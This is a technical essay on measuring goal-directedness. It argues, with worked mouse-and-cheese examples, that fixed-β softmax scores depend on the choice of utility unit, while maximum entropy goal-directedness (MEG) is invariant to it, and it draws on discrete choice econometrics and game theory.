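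The guarantee also depends on the soft values. Some researchers instead use a "Boltzmann-rational" model, which applies the softmax rule to the value each action would have if the agent acted optimally afterwards. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that such a model always gives optimal actions the highest probability, while a maximum causal entropy policy may favour a worse action. That is an advantage, but the Boltzmann-rational model's values do not cancel between steps. With the idle decision in place and β = 1, its accuracy is −1.291 for the mouse that eats on the spot and −1.111 for the mouse that enters the chamber. Multiplying the utilities by four changes these accuracies to −1.064 and −1.189, which reverses their order even though both mice have the same utility function, environment and number of choices.

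### Two mice with different units

Suppose two laboratories each study one mouse. Mouse A always goes to the cheese, and mouse B turns away from it one time in five. The first laboratory writes mouse A's utilities for getting and missing the cheese as +0.1 and −0.1, and the second writes mouse B's as +0.69 and −0.69. Both describe the same preference correctly. At β = 1, mouse A scores 0.095 and mouse B scores 0.193, so the less reliable mouse appears about twice as goal-directed.

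With such small utilities, the model predicts that mouse A will be almost indifferent, giving an approach a probability of only 0.550. The second laboratory's unit happens to nearly maximise mouse B's score, which no unit could raise above 0.193. Mouse A would score higher than mouse B if the first laboratory used any utilities larger than about ±0.22.

Agreeing on a unit for the cheese does not help the laboratories if their environments differ. Suppose utility is the number of grams of cheese eaten. Mouse A chooses between pieces of 1.2 and 1 grams and always takes the larger. Mouse B chooses between pieces of 3 and 1 grams and takes the larger with probability 0.8. Only differences in utility matter, so these choices are equivalent to utilities of ±0.1 and ±1, and the scores are 0.095 for mouse A and 0.166 for mouse B. If both laboratories measure cheese in half-grams instead, all the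 utilities double. Mouse A's score rises to 0.180 and mouse B's falls to −0.125. The starting values of the two environments change by different amounts under the new unit, so the second term of the formula no longer cancels when we compare the mice.

Designers of test environments routinely choose such units. CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where MacDermott and colleagues test their measure, has rewards of +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere. In a single choice between the goal and the cliff, a model with β = 1 gives odds of e²⁰, or about 485 million to one, in favour of the goal. Dividing all the rewards by ten would describe the same task, but the odds would be e², or 7.4 to one. A comparison of fixed-β scores between an agent in CliffWorld and one in another environment therefore depends on which scale the designers chose.

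### Two goals for one mouse

An observer may also want to know which of several goals a single agent pursues. Suppose the cheese is on the right 80 per cent of the time and a mouse always goes to it. The mouse might want the cheese, or it might want to be on the right. The first hypothesis clearly fits the behaviour better, since the mouse goes left whenever the cheese is on the left.

If the utilities are ±1 under both hypotheses, "get the cheese" scores 0.566 and "be on the right" scores 0.166. The order reverses with the units of the two laboratories, ±0.1 for the cheese and ±0.69 for the right-hand side, which give "get the cheese" 0.095 and "be on the right" 0.193. This mouse always gets the cheese and is on the right 80 per cent of the time, so the arithmetic is the same as for mice A and B. With the laboratories' units, "get the cheese" scores lower even though it is correct every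 time, because it predicts each move with a probability of only 0.550, while "be on the right" gives moving right a probability of 0.799 and is wrong one time in five.

Requiring "the same unit" for both goals would not make the comparison independent of the choice of unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction fixes each goal's utility function only up to its own positive factor, so nothing in the mouse's preferences for cheese determines how many units of being on the right equal one unit of cheese. Observing how the mouse trades one against the other would tell us about a third utility function that includes both. Even if we fix the ratio between the units, the common scale still matters. Doubling both sets of utilities, to ±0.2 and ±1.38, puts "get the cheese" ahead again, with 0.180 against 0.080 for "be on the right".

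Some pairs of utility functions tie for every agent because they produce the same model. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a fixed weight on entropy, two reward functions give the same maximum causal entropy policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, by what they call S′-redistribution, or by both. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if a tunnel leads to either of two chambers with equal chance, a reward of 1 in both chambers can become 2 in one and 0 in the other. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves the same result for Boltzmann-rational policies with a given β. Multiplying the rewards by a positive constant is neither potential shaping nor S′-redistribution.

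This sensitivity to scale is harmless and even useful for an observer who infers the reward from behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that an observer who assumes the wrong weight on entropy, but is otherwise right about the model, still infers a reward function that ranks all policies correctly, because the mistake only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant. For mouse B, an observer who assumes β = 2 infers utilities of ±0.347, rather than the ±0.693 they would infer with β = 1, and in both cases concludes that the mouse prefers cheese. An observer who scores a utility function stated in advance cannot rescale it to compensate for a wrong β, so the mistake changes the score.

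### Cutoffs for counting as goal-directed

Sorting systems by whether they have a goal requires a cutoff. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) discuss the same mouse and ask what counts as wanting cheese and how strong the want has to be. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that for nearly all systems, whether they have a goal depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. Some principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones, such as a rock's goal of rolling downhill, and they mention that researchers have used maximum entropy for this.

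Even when the cutoff for the fixed-β score is zero, above which the goal predicts behaviour better than chance, the behaviour needed to reach it depends on the unit. Setting the mouse's score at β = 1 equal to a cutoff and solving for its expected utility gives the probability with which the mouse must approach the cheese to reach that cutoff.

| Utilities | Approach probability needed for a score of 0 | Approach probability needed for a score of 0.1 |
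|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 | 0.525 | out of reach |
| ±0.5 | 0.620 | 0.720 |
| ±1 | 0.717 | 0.767 |
| ±2 | 0.831 | 0.856 |
| ±4 | 0.913 | 0.926 |

Mouse B, which approaches with probability 0.8, passes the cutoffs of 0 and 0.1 at ±1 but fails both at ±2. At ±0.1, even mouse A, which always goes to the cheese, scores below 0.1. An observer can choose the unit so that a cutoff of zero corresponds to any approach probability between 0.5 and 1.

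The argument of Abel and colleagues would apply equally to a behavioural cutoff, such as approaching the cheese at least 75 per cent of the time, because someone has to choose the percentage. Once observers agree on that percentage, though, they will also agree on which mice pass. Two observers can agree on a fixed-β cutoff of 0.1, on what mouse B does and on what it is supposed to prefer, and still classify it differently if one writes its utilities as ±1 and the other as ±2. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. The dependence on units is a more specific defect, because the fit changes while the system and its supposed preferences stay the same.

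## The case for treating scale as a real property of the agent

The reversals in the last section all come from holding β at 1 while the unit of utility changes. Someone who thinks scale is real can answer that this misuses the model. If β measures something about the agent, then "β = 1 with utilities of ±1" and "β = 1 with utilities of ±2" are different claims about the mouse, and its behaviour can show that one of them is wrong.

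### The price of a nat

A soft-optimal policy has the highest value of β · E(U) + H(actions ‖ states). For positive β, dividing by β leaves the best policy unchanged and gives

E(U) + (1/β) · H(actions ‖ states).

Both terms are now in units of utility, so 1/β is an exchange rate, the amount of utility the agent trades for one nat of entropy. Suppose that utility is measured in grams of cheese and the piece weighs 2 grams, so that +1 and −1 have the right difference. Mouse B, which approaches with probability 0.8, then has a β of 0.693 per gram and an exchange rate of 1.44 grams per nat. In half-grams, β is 0.347 and the rate is 2.89 half-grams per nat. Both descriptions predict the same behaviour. Keeping β at 1 in both units would predict different behaviour, because the exchange rate would be 1 gram per nat in the first case and half a gram per nat in the second.

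*Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Braun, 2011) starts from the physics of information to justify penalising an agent for being less random. A gas particle in a box can represent a uniform distribution over positions. Halving the volume narrows the distribution and takes work equal to kT · log 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The conversion rate between information and energy is therefore a property of the physical system, because it depends on the temperature, which stays the same whether the work is expressed in joules or calories.

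Their decision-maker starts from a default policy p₀ and pays for moving away from it. It maximises

E(U) − (1/β) · Σ p · log(p / p₀),

and the solution is proportional to p₀ · exp(β · U). With a uniform default, this is the softmax rule. At mouse B's exchange rate, always approaching the cheese costs 0.693 nats, or exactly 1 unit of utility. It also brings an expected utility of 1, so the net gain is zero, the same as for moving at random. Approaching with probability 0.8 brings 0.6 and costs 0.193 nats, or 0.278 units. The net gain of 0.322 is the highest that any policy achieves. On this account, mouse B's wrong turns are the best it can do at the price it faces.

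The mouse's behaviour also depends on its default. If it goes right by default with probability 0.7, then at the same exchange rate it approaches cheese on the right with probability 0.903 and cheese on the left with probability 0.632.

Golman notes in *Homogeneity Bias* that the softmax rule can also describe players who maximise utility perfectly but must make an effort to carry out any strategy. In both accounts, how heavily the penalty weighs against utility is a fact about the agent, but the form of the penalty is an assumption. The gas is an idealised system, and the attention or effort a mouse uses need not be proportional to nats.

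### A unit taken from behaviour

Two years earlier, Ortega and Braun, in *A conversion between utility and information* (2009), had reversed the usual order and derived rewards from probabilities. They require three things of a reward. It must be a real number. The reward for two events together must be the reward for the first plus the reward for the second given the first, so that coffee and a croissant are worth the coffee plus the croissant given that one already has the coffee. And one event must have a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable. They prove that the reward must then be

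r = k · log P, with k greater than 0.

Rewards add when probabilities multiply, and only a logarithm turns products into sums while preserving order, so reward must be proportional to the logarithm of probability. The constant of proportionality, k, sets the unit. With k = 1 and a natural logarithm, rewards are in nats.

For mouse B, this assigns a reward of log 0.8 = −0.223 to approaching and log 0.2 = −1.609 to turning away. The difference is 1.386, so the mouse's utilities are ±0.693, up to an additive constant. Utilities of ±1 or ±2 would describe this mouse incorrectly.

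Regular errors seem to supply the scale that von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction leaves out. Their agents never err, so the only evidence of how strongly they prefer one prospect to another is which lotteries they choose. An agent that errs at a regular rate provides more evidence. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* shows that even unlimited data on error-free choices between lotteries determine the reward only up to a positive factor, while softmax choices with a known β determine that factor too. The paper adds that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on enough repetitions to learn every choice probability.

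The argument depends mostly on the third of Ortega and Braun's requirements, and there are good reasons to resist it. A mouse offered two identical pieces of cheese takes each one half the time, so taking either has a reward of −0.693. Approaching a single piece with probability 0.8 has a reward of −0.223, although the cheese is the same. A mouse that badly wants cheese but cannot smell it moves at random, so it is assigned the same rewards as a mouse that does not care about cheese. Mouse A never turns away, so turning away has a reward of minus infinity for it, whatever the size of the cheese.

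Utilities derived from behaviour in this way necessarily predict that behaviour. A mouse that goes right four times in five for no reason receives a utility function that favours the right. As with Dennett's lectern, the goal is chosen to fit what the observer already knew. Testing a goal requires stating it beforehand, and Ortega and Braun's second theorem applies to that case. Take any list of desirabilities that has an upper limit and covers countably many outcomes, and multiply it by any positive number β for which the exponentials of the results have a finite sum. Some probability distribution then has rewards equal to the multiplied list plus a constant. The axioms do not determine β. Behaviour sets the unit when the utilities are derived from it, but not when an analyst supplies them.

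### The weight of what the observer leaves out

Economists and transport researchers use the same parameter, β, in the logit model of discrete choice. As Hess and Rose (2012) explain in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, the model splits the utility of each option into a part V that the researcher describes and a random term for everything else. The chooser picks the option with the highest total utility. If the random terms are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on one side, the probability of choosing option i is exp(βVᵢ) / Σ exp(βVⱼ).

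Here β is the scale parameter, and the random terms have a standard deviation of 1.28/β. For mouse B, with utilities of ±1, the standard deviation is 1.85 for each direction's random term and 2.62 for the difference between the two terms. The cheese contributes a utility difference of 2. In this reading, mouse B makes no mistakes, because it turns away when a draught, a noise or the scent of a cat outweighs the cheese.

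In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) describe differences in scale between people as differences in how much their choices depend on factors outside the model. Someone whose choices depend mostly on those factors has small coefficients for the factors inside the model. On this account, scale measures how much the stated goal matters relative to everything else that influences the agent, which is close to what a measure of goal-directedness is supposed to capture.

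But "everything else" depends on what the observer recorded. Suppose mouse B turns away exactly when it smells a cat, which happens on 20 per cent of trials. An observer who ignores the scent fits a β of 0.693, while one who records it can predict every move, so the fitted weights grow without limit. The mouse is the same in both cases, so the scale here depends on both the mouse and the factors the observer records.

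Scale also complicates comparisons between groups. Suppose two groups of mice choose between pieces of cheese of different sizes at different distances. The fitted weights are 2 per gram and −1 per metre for the first group, and 1 per gram and −0.5 per metre for the second. Both groups would walk two metres further for one more gram, so they may have the same preferences and differ only in how randomly they choose. Comparing only the cheese weights could therefore make the second group seem to care half as much about cheese.

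In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a two-stage test for this. The analyst first fits a separate model to each group, then a joint model in which the second group's weights are the first group's multiplied by a common factor. If the joint model predicts the choices about as well under a likelihood ratio test, the analyst accepts that the groups share their preferences up to scale. If it fits clearly worse, the preferences themselves differ, and no single factor describes the difference between the groups. The second stage tests whether the common factor differs from 1, which makes sense only if the analyst has accepted that the preferences are shared.

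The test only works with more than one feature. With K features, the separate models have 2K free parameters and the joint model has K + 1. With two features, the joint model has three parameters to the separate models' four, so it can fit worse. If cheese is the only feature, both have two, so the joint model always fits as well as the separate ones, and we cannot tell from the data whether one mouse wants cheese less or chooses more randomly.

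Later researchers tried to separate scale from taste for individuals without using a measured characteristic to identify the noisier choosers. Louviere and others had argued that much of the apparent variety in people's tastes is variety in scale. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2010) presents a model that contains both kinds of variation and compares it on ten data sets with models that allow only one.

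Hess and Rose accept that people differ in scale but think it is misguided to try to isolate random differences in it. Only the product of scale and taste enters the choice probabilities, which is why the scale can be fixed at 1. A model that multiplies random tastes by a random scale is equivalent to one with suitably correlated random weights, and Hess and Rose attribute its better fit to the more flexible distribution of those weights.

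Hess and Train illustrate the problem with buyers of efficient appliances, who may receive rebates or cheap loans. Some buyers respond strongly to both offers, while others dislike borrowing and so prefer rebates. Differences in scale also make every coefficient larger for some buyers than for others. If the estimated correlation between the two coefficients is 0.3, it combines all three effects, and an analyst cannot tell from the choices how much each contributes. With five coefficients, an unrestricted model has ten correlation parameters. The usual version of the generalised model has only one, which captures correlation from any source. An analyst can test whether scale alone could produce the pattern, but passing the test does not show that it did.

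This criticism does not rule out Swait and Louviere's approach, because Hess and Rose exempt models that tie scale to measured facts about the chooser or the choice. They warn, however, that the scale estimates in such models may still reflect unexplained differences in taste. They expect that a separate source of measurements, alongside the choices, could distinguish differences in scale from differences in taste.

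### When the stakes rise

If an agent has a stable β per gram of cheese, larger stakes should make its choices less random by a predictable amount. If mouse B chooses the cheese with odds of 4 to 1, doubling the piece should square the odds to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.941, and halving it should reduce them to 2 to 1, or 0.667. If the mouse instead chooses the cheese with probability 0.8 at every size, as it would in models that normalise utilities by the range on offer, β per gram is not a fixed property of the mouse.

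Economists have tested a similar prediction in games. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player chooses at random, favouring actions with higher expected payoffs, and correctly anticipates the randomness of the others. The logit version uses the softmax rule. Suppose a mouse and a cat each choose the left or right tunnel. The mouse gets 4 if it goes left and the cat goes right, 1 if it goes right and the cat goes left, and nothing if they meet. The cat gets 1 if they meet. In the Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, the mouse goes left with probability 0.5 and the cat with probability 0.8. Multiplying all payoffs by four changes neither probability. In the logit equilibrium with β = 1, the mouse goes left with probability 0.722 and the cat with probability 0.609. Quadrupling the payoffs changes these to 0.650 and 0.769, both closer to the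 Nash equilibrium.

McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, looked for such shifts in experiments with asymmetric games in which two players have two actions each and the only equilibrium requires both to randomise. They found "little support" for the predictions about payoff size. A version of the model that allows players to differ in responsiveness fitted the data significantly better.

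This counts against a single β for a whole pool of players, but less clearly against a stable β for each one. A group can seem to respond far too little to the stakes even when every member follows the softmax rule with a fixed β. Suppose half of a group of mice have β = 0.1 and half have β = 5, with utilities of ±1. The group approaches the cheese 77.5 per cent of the time. If the stakes quadruple, a single softmax rule fitted to that figure predicts 99.3 per cent. The actual figure would be 84.5 per cent, because the reliable mice have almost no room to improve and the unreliable ones improve slowly.

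Later experiments fit this reading. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer found significant evidence that random choice responds to payoffs and that the strength of this response differs between people. Answering the narrower question of whether one person's β stays the same as the stakes change requires repeated choices by that person at several stakes.

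A good fit within a single game would not establish that scale is a real property of the agent. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that quantal response equilibrium in general can accommodate any distribution of behaviour in any normal-form game, even under strong restrictions on the random terms. The logit version with one β is much less flexible, but the theorem shows how much the test depends on such additional assumptions. For scale, the key assumption is that β stays the same when the payoffs change.

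### What behaviour can identify

Doubling β has the same effect as doubling the utilities, so one policy in one environment determines only their product. Mouse B's behaviour even fits a negative β with the signs of the utilities reversed, which describes a mouse that dislikes cheese and systematically does what it dislikes. The results on softmax behaviour in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* are consistent with this because they take β as given. A softmax model with an unknown positive β leaves one positive factor undetermined, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does.

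Watching the same agent in more environments can remove other ambiguities about its reward, but it can't separate the scale of the agent's utilities from its rationality, β. If both stay the same throughout, halving one and doubling the other fits the data from every environment equally well.

Inferring an agent's reward is harder when its way of choosing must be inferred from the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate report a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that some degenerate solutions always remain if the learner favours the simplest overall combination of the two. Some assumption about how the agent chooses therefore has to come from a source other than the behaviour and the preference for simplicity.

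A wrong β does not change the inferred ranking of policies, and Skalse and Abate prove that this also holds for Boltzmann-rational behaviour. The error matters when someone combines the inferred utilities with utilities from another source. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that getting the cheese is worth 1.386 more to mouse B than missing it, and one who assumes β = 2 infers 0.693. Both values fit the mouse's past behaviour equally well. Suppose a designer now adds a penalty of 1 unit for approaching, stated in advance. The first observer infers that approaching is still worthwhile and predicts that the mouse will do so with probability 0.595, while the second infers that it is not and predicts 0.351.

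Varying known stakes for one agent provides the missing information in two steps. The first step finds ratios of utility without knowing β. Under the softmax rule, an agent making a single choice between two options is equally likely to choose either one exactly when their expected utilities are equal, whatever β is. Suppose a mouse is equally likely to choose 1 gram of cheese for certain or a 0.6 chance of 2 grams. If no cheese has utility 0 and 2 grams has utility 1, then 1 gram has utility 0.6. The second step measures β on this utility scale. If the mouse chooses 2 grams over nothing with probability 0.95, then β is 2.94, the logarithm of the odds, because the two options differ in utility by 1.

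From the two numbers together, we can predict that the mouse will choose 1 gram over nothing with probability 0.854. If it chooses at that rate, the result supports the assumption that β is constant. Without the lotteries, an observer who assumed that utility is proportional to weight would have predicted 0.813 and mistaken the mouse's diminishing interest in extra cheese for a change in β.

Another way is to vary something that should affect only the randomness. An experimenter might dim the lights while mice choose by size and distance. If all the weights shrink by the same factor, a fall in β explains the change, assuming darkness does not alter what the mice want.

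This procedure gives β relative to a physical quantity, in nats per 2 grams of cheese. It does not give utility an absolute unit, but the case for treating scale as a real property of the agent doesn't require one.

### Units from outside and units from the analyst

When utility has a physical unit, β allows comparisons between agents that the fixed-β score does not. Suppose mouse B chooses between pieces of 3 and 1 grams and takes the larger with probability 0.8, while mouse C chooses between 1.2 and 1 grams and takes the larger with probability 0.95. If utility is proportional to weight, β is 0.693 per gram for mouse B and 14.7 per gram for mouse C. Measuring weight in half-grams halves both numbers, but mouse C is still about 21 times as sensitive to weight. This comparison requires measuring β for each mouse, and setting β to 1 for both would discard the difference in sensitivity.

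The unit can also come from how an agent was made. A designer might train a simulated mouse to maximise reward plus entropy, with a weight of 1 on the entropy. Raising the rewards from ±1 to ±2 while keeping that weight produces a mouse that goes to the cheese more reliably, so the scale is a real feature of the training. Anyone who describes the first mouse with rewards of ±2 must also double the weight on entropy.

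An analyst who writes down ±1 for "get the cheese" because the numbers are convenient has neither source of units. The same is true of the +10 and −10 rewards in CliffWorld if the analyst knows only the agent's behaviour. The analyst can still treat "β = 1 in these units" as a hypothesis about the agent, but a low score may then mean only that the units were badly chosen. It gives no reason to conclude that the agent lacks the goal.

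## The case for fitting the scale to the behaviour: maximum entropy goal-directedness

An analyst who has no unit for utility can fit β to the agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues do this with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), although neither β nor the softmax rule appears in their definition. For each expected utility that an agent could attain, the definition takes the most random policy that attains it.

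### One policy for each level of success

The definition needs a model in which an observer can swap the agent's policy for another and work out the result. MacDermott and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Its variables are decisions, chance events and utilities. Each chance event and utility has probabilities that depend on the variables with arrows into it. In the mouse's diagram, an arrow runs from the cheese's position to the mouse's movement, because the mouse sees where the cheese is. Position and movement determine whether the mouse gets the cheese, which determines the utility. The diagram describes the world except for the utility variable, which is the observer's hypothesis about the mouse.

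The diagram leaves the probabilities of the movement open, so the observer can insert any policy π and calculate its expected utility E_π(U). The attainable expected utilities are

att(U) = all numbers u for which some policy π has E_π(U) = u.

For utilities of +1 and −1, the attainable expected utilities are the numbers from −1 to 1. For each attainable u, Π(U, u) is the set of policies with the highest causal entropy among those with expected utility u. At u = 0.6, the only such policy approaches the cheese with probability 0.8 whichever side it is on. The union of these sets over all attainable u is the maximum entropy policy set Π(U). For the mouse, it contains one policy for every approach probability from 0 to 1.

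MEG is the best predictive accuracy that any policy in this set achieves, minus that of the uniform policy:

MEG(π, U) = max over q in Π(U) of E_π( Σ [ log q(action | what the agent knew) − log(1/n) ] ),

where the sum runs over the decisions and n is the number of actions available at each. The average runs over the behaviour of the agent, whose policy is π, and q is the model. Because Π(U) covers every level of success, an agent can score well without being optimal.

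If the model approaches with probability r, its accuracy for mouse B is 0.8 · log r + 0.2 · log(1 − r). This is highest at r = 0.8, where it equals −0.500. Mouse B therefore has a MEG of −0.500 + 0.693 = 0.193. For mouse A, the best model approaches with certainty and has an accuracy of 0, so the MEG is 0.693.

### Why the unit drops out

Suppose a second observer replaces U with U′ = a·U + b, where a is not zero. A policy with expected utility u on the first scale has expected utility a·u + b on the second. No other u gives the same value, so the policies that satisfy E(U) = u are exactly those that satisfy E(U′) = a·u + b. Causal entropy does not depend on the utility function, so the most random of these policies is the same for both observers. This holds for every attainable u, so Π(U) and Π(U′) are the same set. MEG is a maximum over this set, so the two observers get the same MEG for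 every agent.

Changing the unit changes only each policy's label. The policy that approaches with probability 0.8 has an expected utility of 0.6 if the utilities are +1 and −1, 1.2 if they are +2 and −2, and 0.8 if they are 1 and 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use +1 and −1 in their example but label this policy 0.8, which would be right for 1 and 0.) Fixing β at 1 selects one policy from the set by a label that depends on the unit, whereas maximising over the whole set does not use the labels.

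The proof does not use the softmax rule, so it covers any causal influence diagram, including ones where the agent has forgotten or cannot see part of the situation. It fails only when a is zero, because every policy then has expected utility b and the set shrinks to the uniform policy.

With MEG, the reversals between the two laboratories disappear. Mouse A scores 0.693 and mouse B scores 0.193, whether their utilities are ±0.1, ±0.69 or any other size. For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, which is on the right 80 per cent of the time, "get the cheese" scores 0.693 and "be on the right" scores 0.193 in all units. A cutoff of 0.1 is now a fixed standard of behaviour, which a mouse that favours the cheese meets if it approaches the cheese with a probability of at least 0.720.

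MEG discards information that β can provide when utility has a physical unit. A mouse that takes the larger of two pieces with probability 0.8 has a MEG of 0.193 whether the pieces weigh 3 and 1 grams or 1.2 and 1 grams. Its β is 0.693 per gram in the first case and 6.93 per gram in the second. Reporting the fitted β along with MEG would therefore show how sensitive the mouse is to weight.

### Pursuit and avoidance

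The proof also holds when the factor a is negative, because multiplying by a negative number still keeps unequal expected utilities unequal. So MEG stays the same if the mouse's utilities are reversed, with missing the cheese worth +1 and getting it −1. For the same reason, a mouse that approaches the cheese with probability 0.2 has a MEG of 0.193, like mouse B, and a mouse that always runs away has a MEG of 0.693, like mouse A. Some attainable expected utilities are lower than that of random movement, and the policies that attain them have a negative β.

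MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how likely it is that an agent's performance on a utility function is an accident. Turning away from cheese every time is as unlikely to be an accident as always going to it. A reader who criticised other parts of the paper in an online exchange welcomed this property, wanting a high score relative to human values both for a superintelligence that serves those values and for one that has them with the sign reversed.

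The unsigned score measures whether cheese matters to the mouse, not whether the mouse wants it, so it ranks the mouse that always runs away above mouse B. It also fits poorly with MacDermott and colleagues' verbal definition, which is based on how well the hypothesis that the agent is optimising U predicts its behaviour. The hypothesis that a mouse wants cheese predicts running away worse than chance does.

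They offer a signed variant for anyone who finds this unsatisfactory. It multiplies MEG by the sign of

E_π(U) − E_uniform(U),

so that an agent that does worse than random gets a negative score. The mouse that approaches with probability 0.2 then scores −0.193. The performance ratio in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which compares an agent's results with what its capabilities allow, is likewise negative for worse-than-random behaviour. A positive factor a leaves signed MEG unchanged and a negative one reverses it. Signed MEG therefore ignores the conventional unit and zero of utility, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires, but still registers a reversal of preferences.

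Another option would be to allow only models with β of zero or more. A mouse that avoids cheese would then score zero, so the score would no longer distinguish it from a mouse that ignores cheese.

### Finding the best β

MacDermott and colleagues prove that in a Markov decision process, Π(U) consists of the soft-optimal policies, one for each attainable expected utility. The attainable values form an interval from the worst to the best, because expected utility changes continuously with the policy. Inside the interval, the proof uses Ziebart's theorem with the utility function as the only feature and β as its weight. The two ends correspond to β going to plus or minus infinity.

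MacDermott and colleagues describe the policy at the upper end as choosing uniformly among the best actions. This is correct for a single decision but not always for several. Suppose a mouse chooses between two doors. Behind the left door it chooses between two equally good pieces of cheese, and behind the right door between one such piece and nothing. Both doors are optimal, but the most random optimal policy takes the left door with probability 2/3, because the mouse can choose randomly again behind it. The soft-optimal policies approach this policy as β grows, so the theorem is unaffected.

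Finding MEG now means finding the best β. If F(β) stands for the part of the accuracy formula that does not depend on the agent, then

accuracy = β · E_π(U) − F(β).

The formula also holds when the agent is the model itself, whose accuracy is minus its own entropy. Writing π_β for the model and E_β(U) for its expected utility, this gives

F(β) = β · E_β(U) + H(π_β).

This is the highest value of β · E(U) + H that any policy achieves. If β rises by a small amount δ, the value of the policy π_β rises by δ · E_β(U). Switching to the policy that is best for the new β adds only an amount of order δ². The slope of F is therefore E_β(U), and the slope of the accuracy is

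E_π(U) − E_β(U),

the agent's expected utility minus the model's. The best finite β is the one at which the two are equal.

The accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so a search for the best β cannot get stuck at a lower one. For each policy, β · E(U) + H is a straight line in β, and F is the maximum of these lines at each β, so F curves upwards. The accuracy is a straight line minus F, so it curves downwards.

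MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm climbs this slope. Starting with some β and a step size α, it computes the soft values backwards from the last step and obtains the model's policy from the softmax rule. It then subtracts the model's expected utility from the agent's, multiplies the difference by α and adds the result to β. It repeats these steps until β settles, then returns the model's accuracy minus that of the uniform policy. The algorithm does not need an explicit causal diagram, but the analyst must be able to run other policies in the agent's environment, because they cannot work out what the model would achieve there from a recording of the agent alone.

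For mouse B with utilities of ±1, the slope is 0.6 − tanh β. Starting at β = 0 with a step size of 1, the algorithm updates β to 0.6, 0.663, 0.683 and 0.689, converging to log 2 ≈ 0.693. For mouse A, the slope 1 − tanh β is always positive, so β grows without bound. The score still approaches a finite value, mouse A's MEG of 0.693, and matches it to three decimal places by β = 4.

Doubling the utilities halves the best β for mouse B to 0.347 and leaves its MEG at 0.193. But the step size the algorithm needs still depends on the unit. The slope is now 1.2 − 2 · tanh 2β, and with a step size of 1 the algorithm overshoots and ends up alternating between values of β near 0.15 and 0.77. A step size of 1/4 fixes this and reproduces the original sequence of policies exactly. In general, multiplying the utilities by a has the same effect on the search as multiplying the step size by a², so an analyst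 who changes units should adjust the step size or check that the search has converged.

| Probability of approach | Best β for ±1 | Best β for ±2 | MEG | Signed MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mouse A) | ∞ | ∞ | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 (mouse B) | 0.693 | 0.347 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.693 | −0.347 | 0.193 | −0.193 |
| 0 | −∞ | −∞ | 0.693 | −0.693 |

Fitting β to the same recordings used to estimate MEG makes the estimate too high on average, although the error vanishes as recordings accumulate. MacDermott and colleagues claim that averaging over recordings gives an unbiased estimate, which is true for any β chosen in advance. For an indifferent mouse, whose true MEG is 0, a single trial gives a best β of plus or minus infinity and an estimated MEG of 0.693, whichever way the mouse went. With ten trials the estimate averages 0.053. An observer can avoid the upward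 bias by fitting β to half of the recordings and scoring it on the other half.

### What the fitted score measures

At the best β, the model has the same expected utility as the agent. The model's accuracy for the agent is then β · E_β(U) − F(β), which is minus the model's own entropy. The uniform policy's accuracy is likewise minus its own entropy, so

MEG = entropy of the uniform policy − entropy of the most random policy with the agent's expected utility.

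For mouse B, this is 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193. For a mouse that can also stay where it is (utility 0) and has an expected utility of 0.5, it is log 3 − 0.901 = 0.198. The equation also holds in the limit as β goes to infinity.

The agent's own entropy does not appear in the equation. The lopsided mouse always approaches cheese on the left, but approaches cheese on the right only with probability 0.6. It is less random than mouse B, yet the best model for both mice approaches with probability 0.8 on either side. This model matches mouse B exactly, and the expected loss is 0.500. The lopsided mouse has an entropy of only 0.337, but the mismatch with the model adds 0.163, so the expected loss is also 0.500. MEG therefore measures how much the agent's success constrains its behaviour, not how deterministic that behaviour is.

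MEG has a simple interpretation in the forecasting game behind the maximum entropy principle. A forecaster who knows nothing about a mouse can guarantee a loss of 0.693 by giving both directions equal probability. If she learns that the mouse's expected utility is 0.6, she can guarantee a loss of 0.500. MEG is the difference between these two losses, 0.193. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves the game's result for sequences of decisions and for a family of losses that includes the logarithmic one.

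MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Each trial with mouse B adds 0.193 on average to the log odds in favour of the fitted model. If the fitted model and the random policy were equally likely at the start, the odds after 20 trials would typically be about 47 to 1. With mouse A, every trial doubles the odds.

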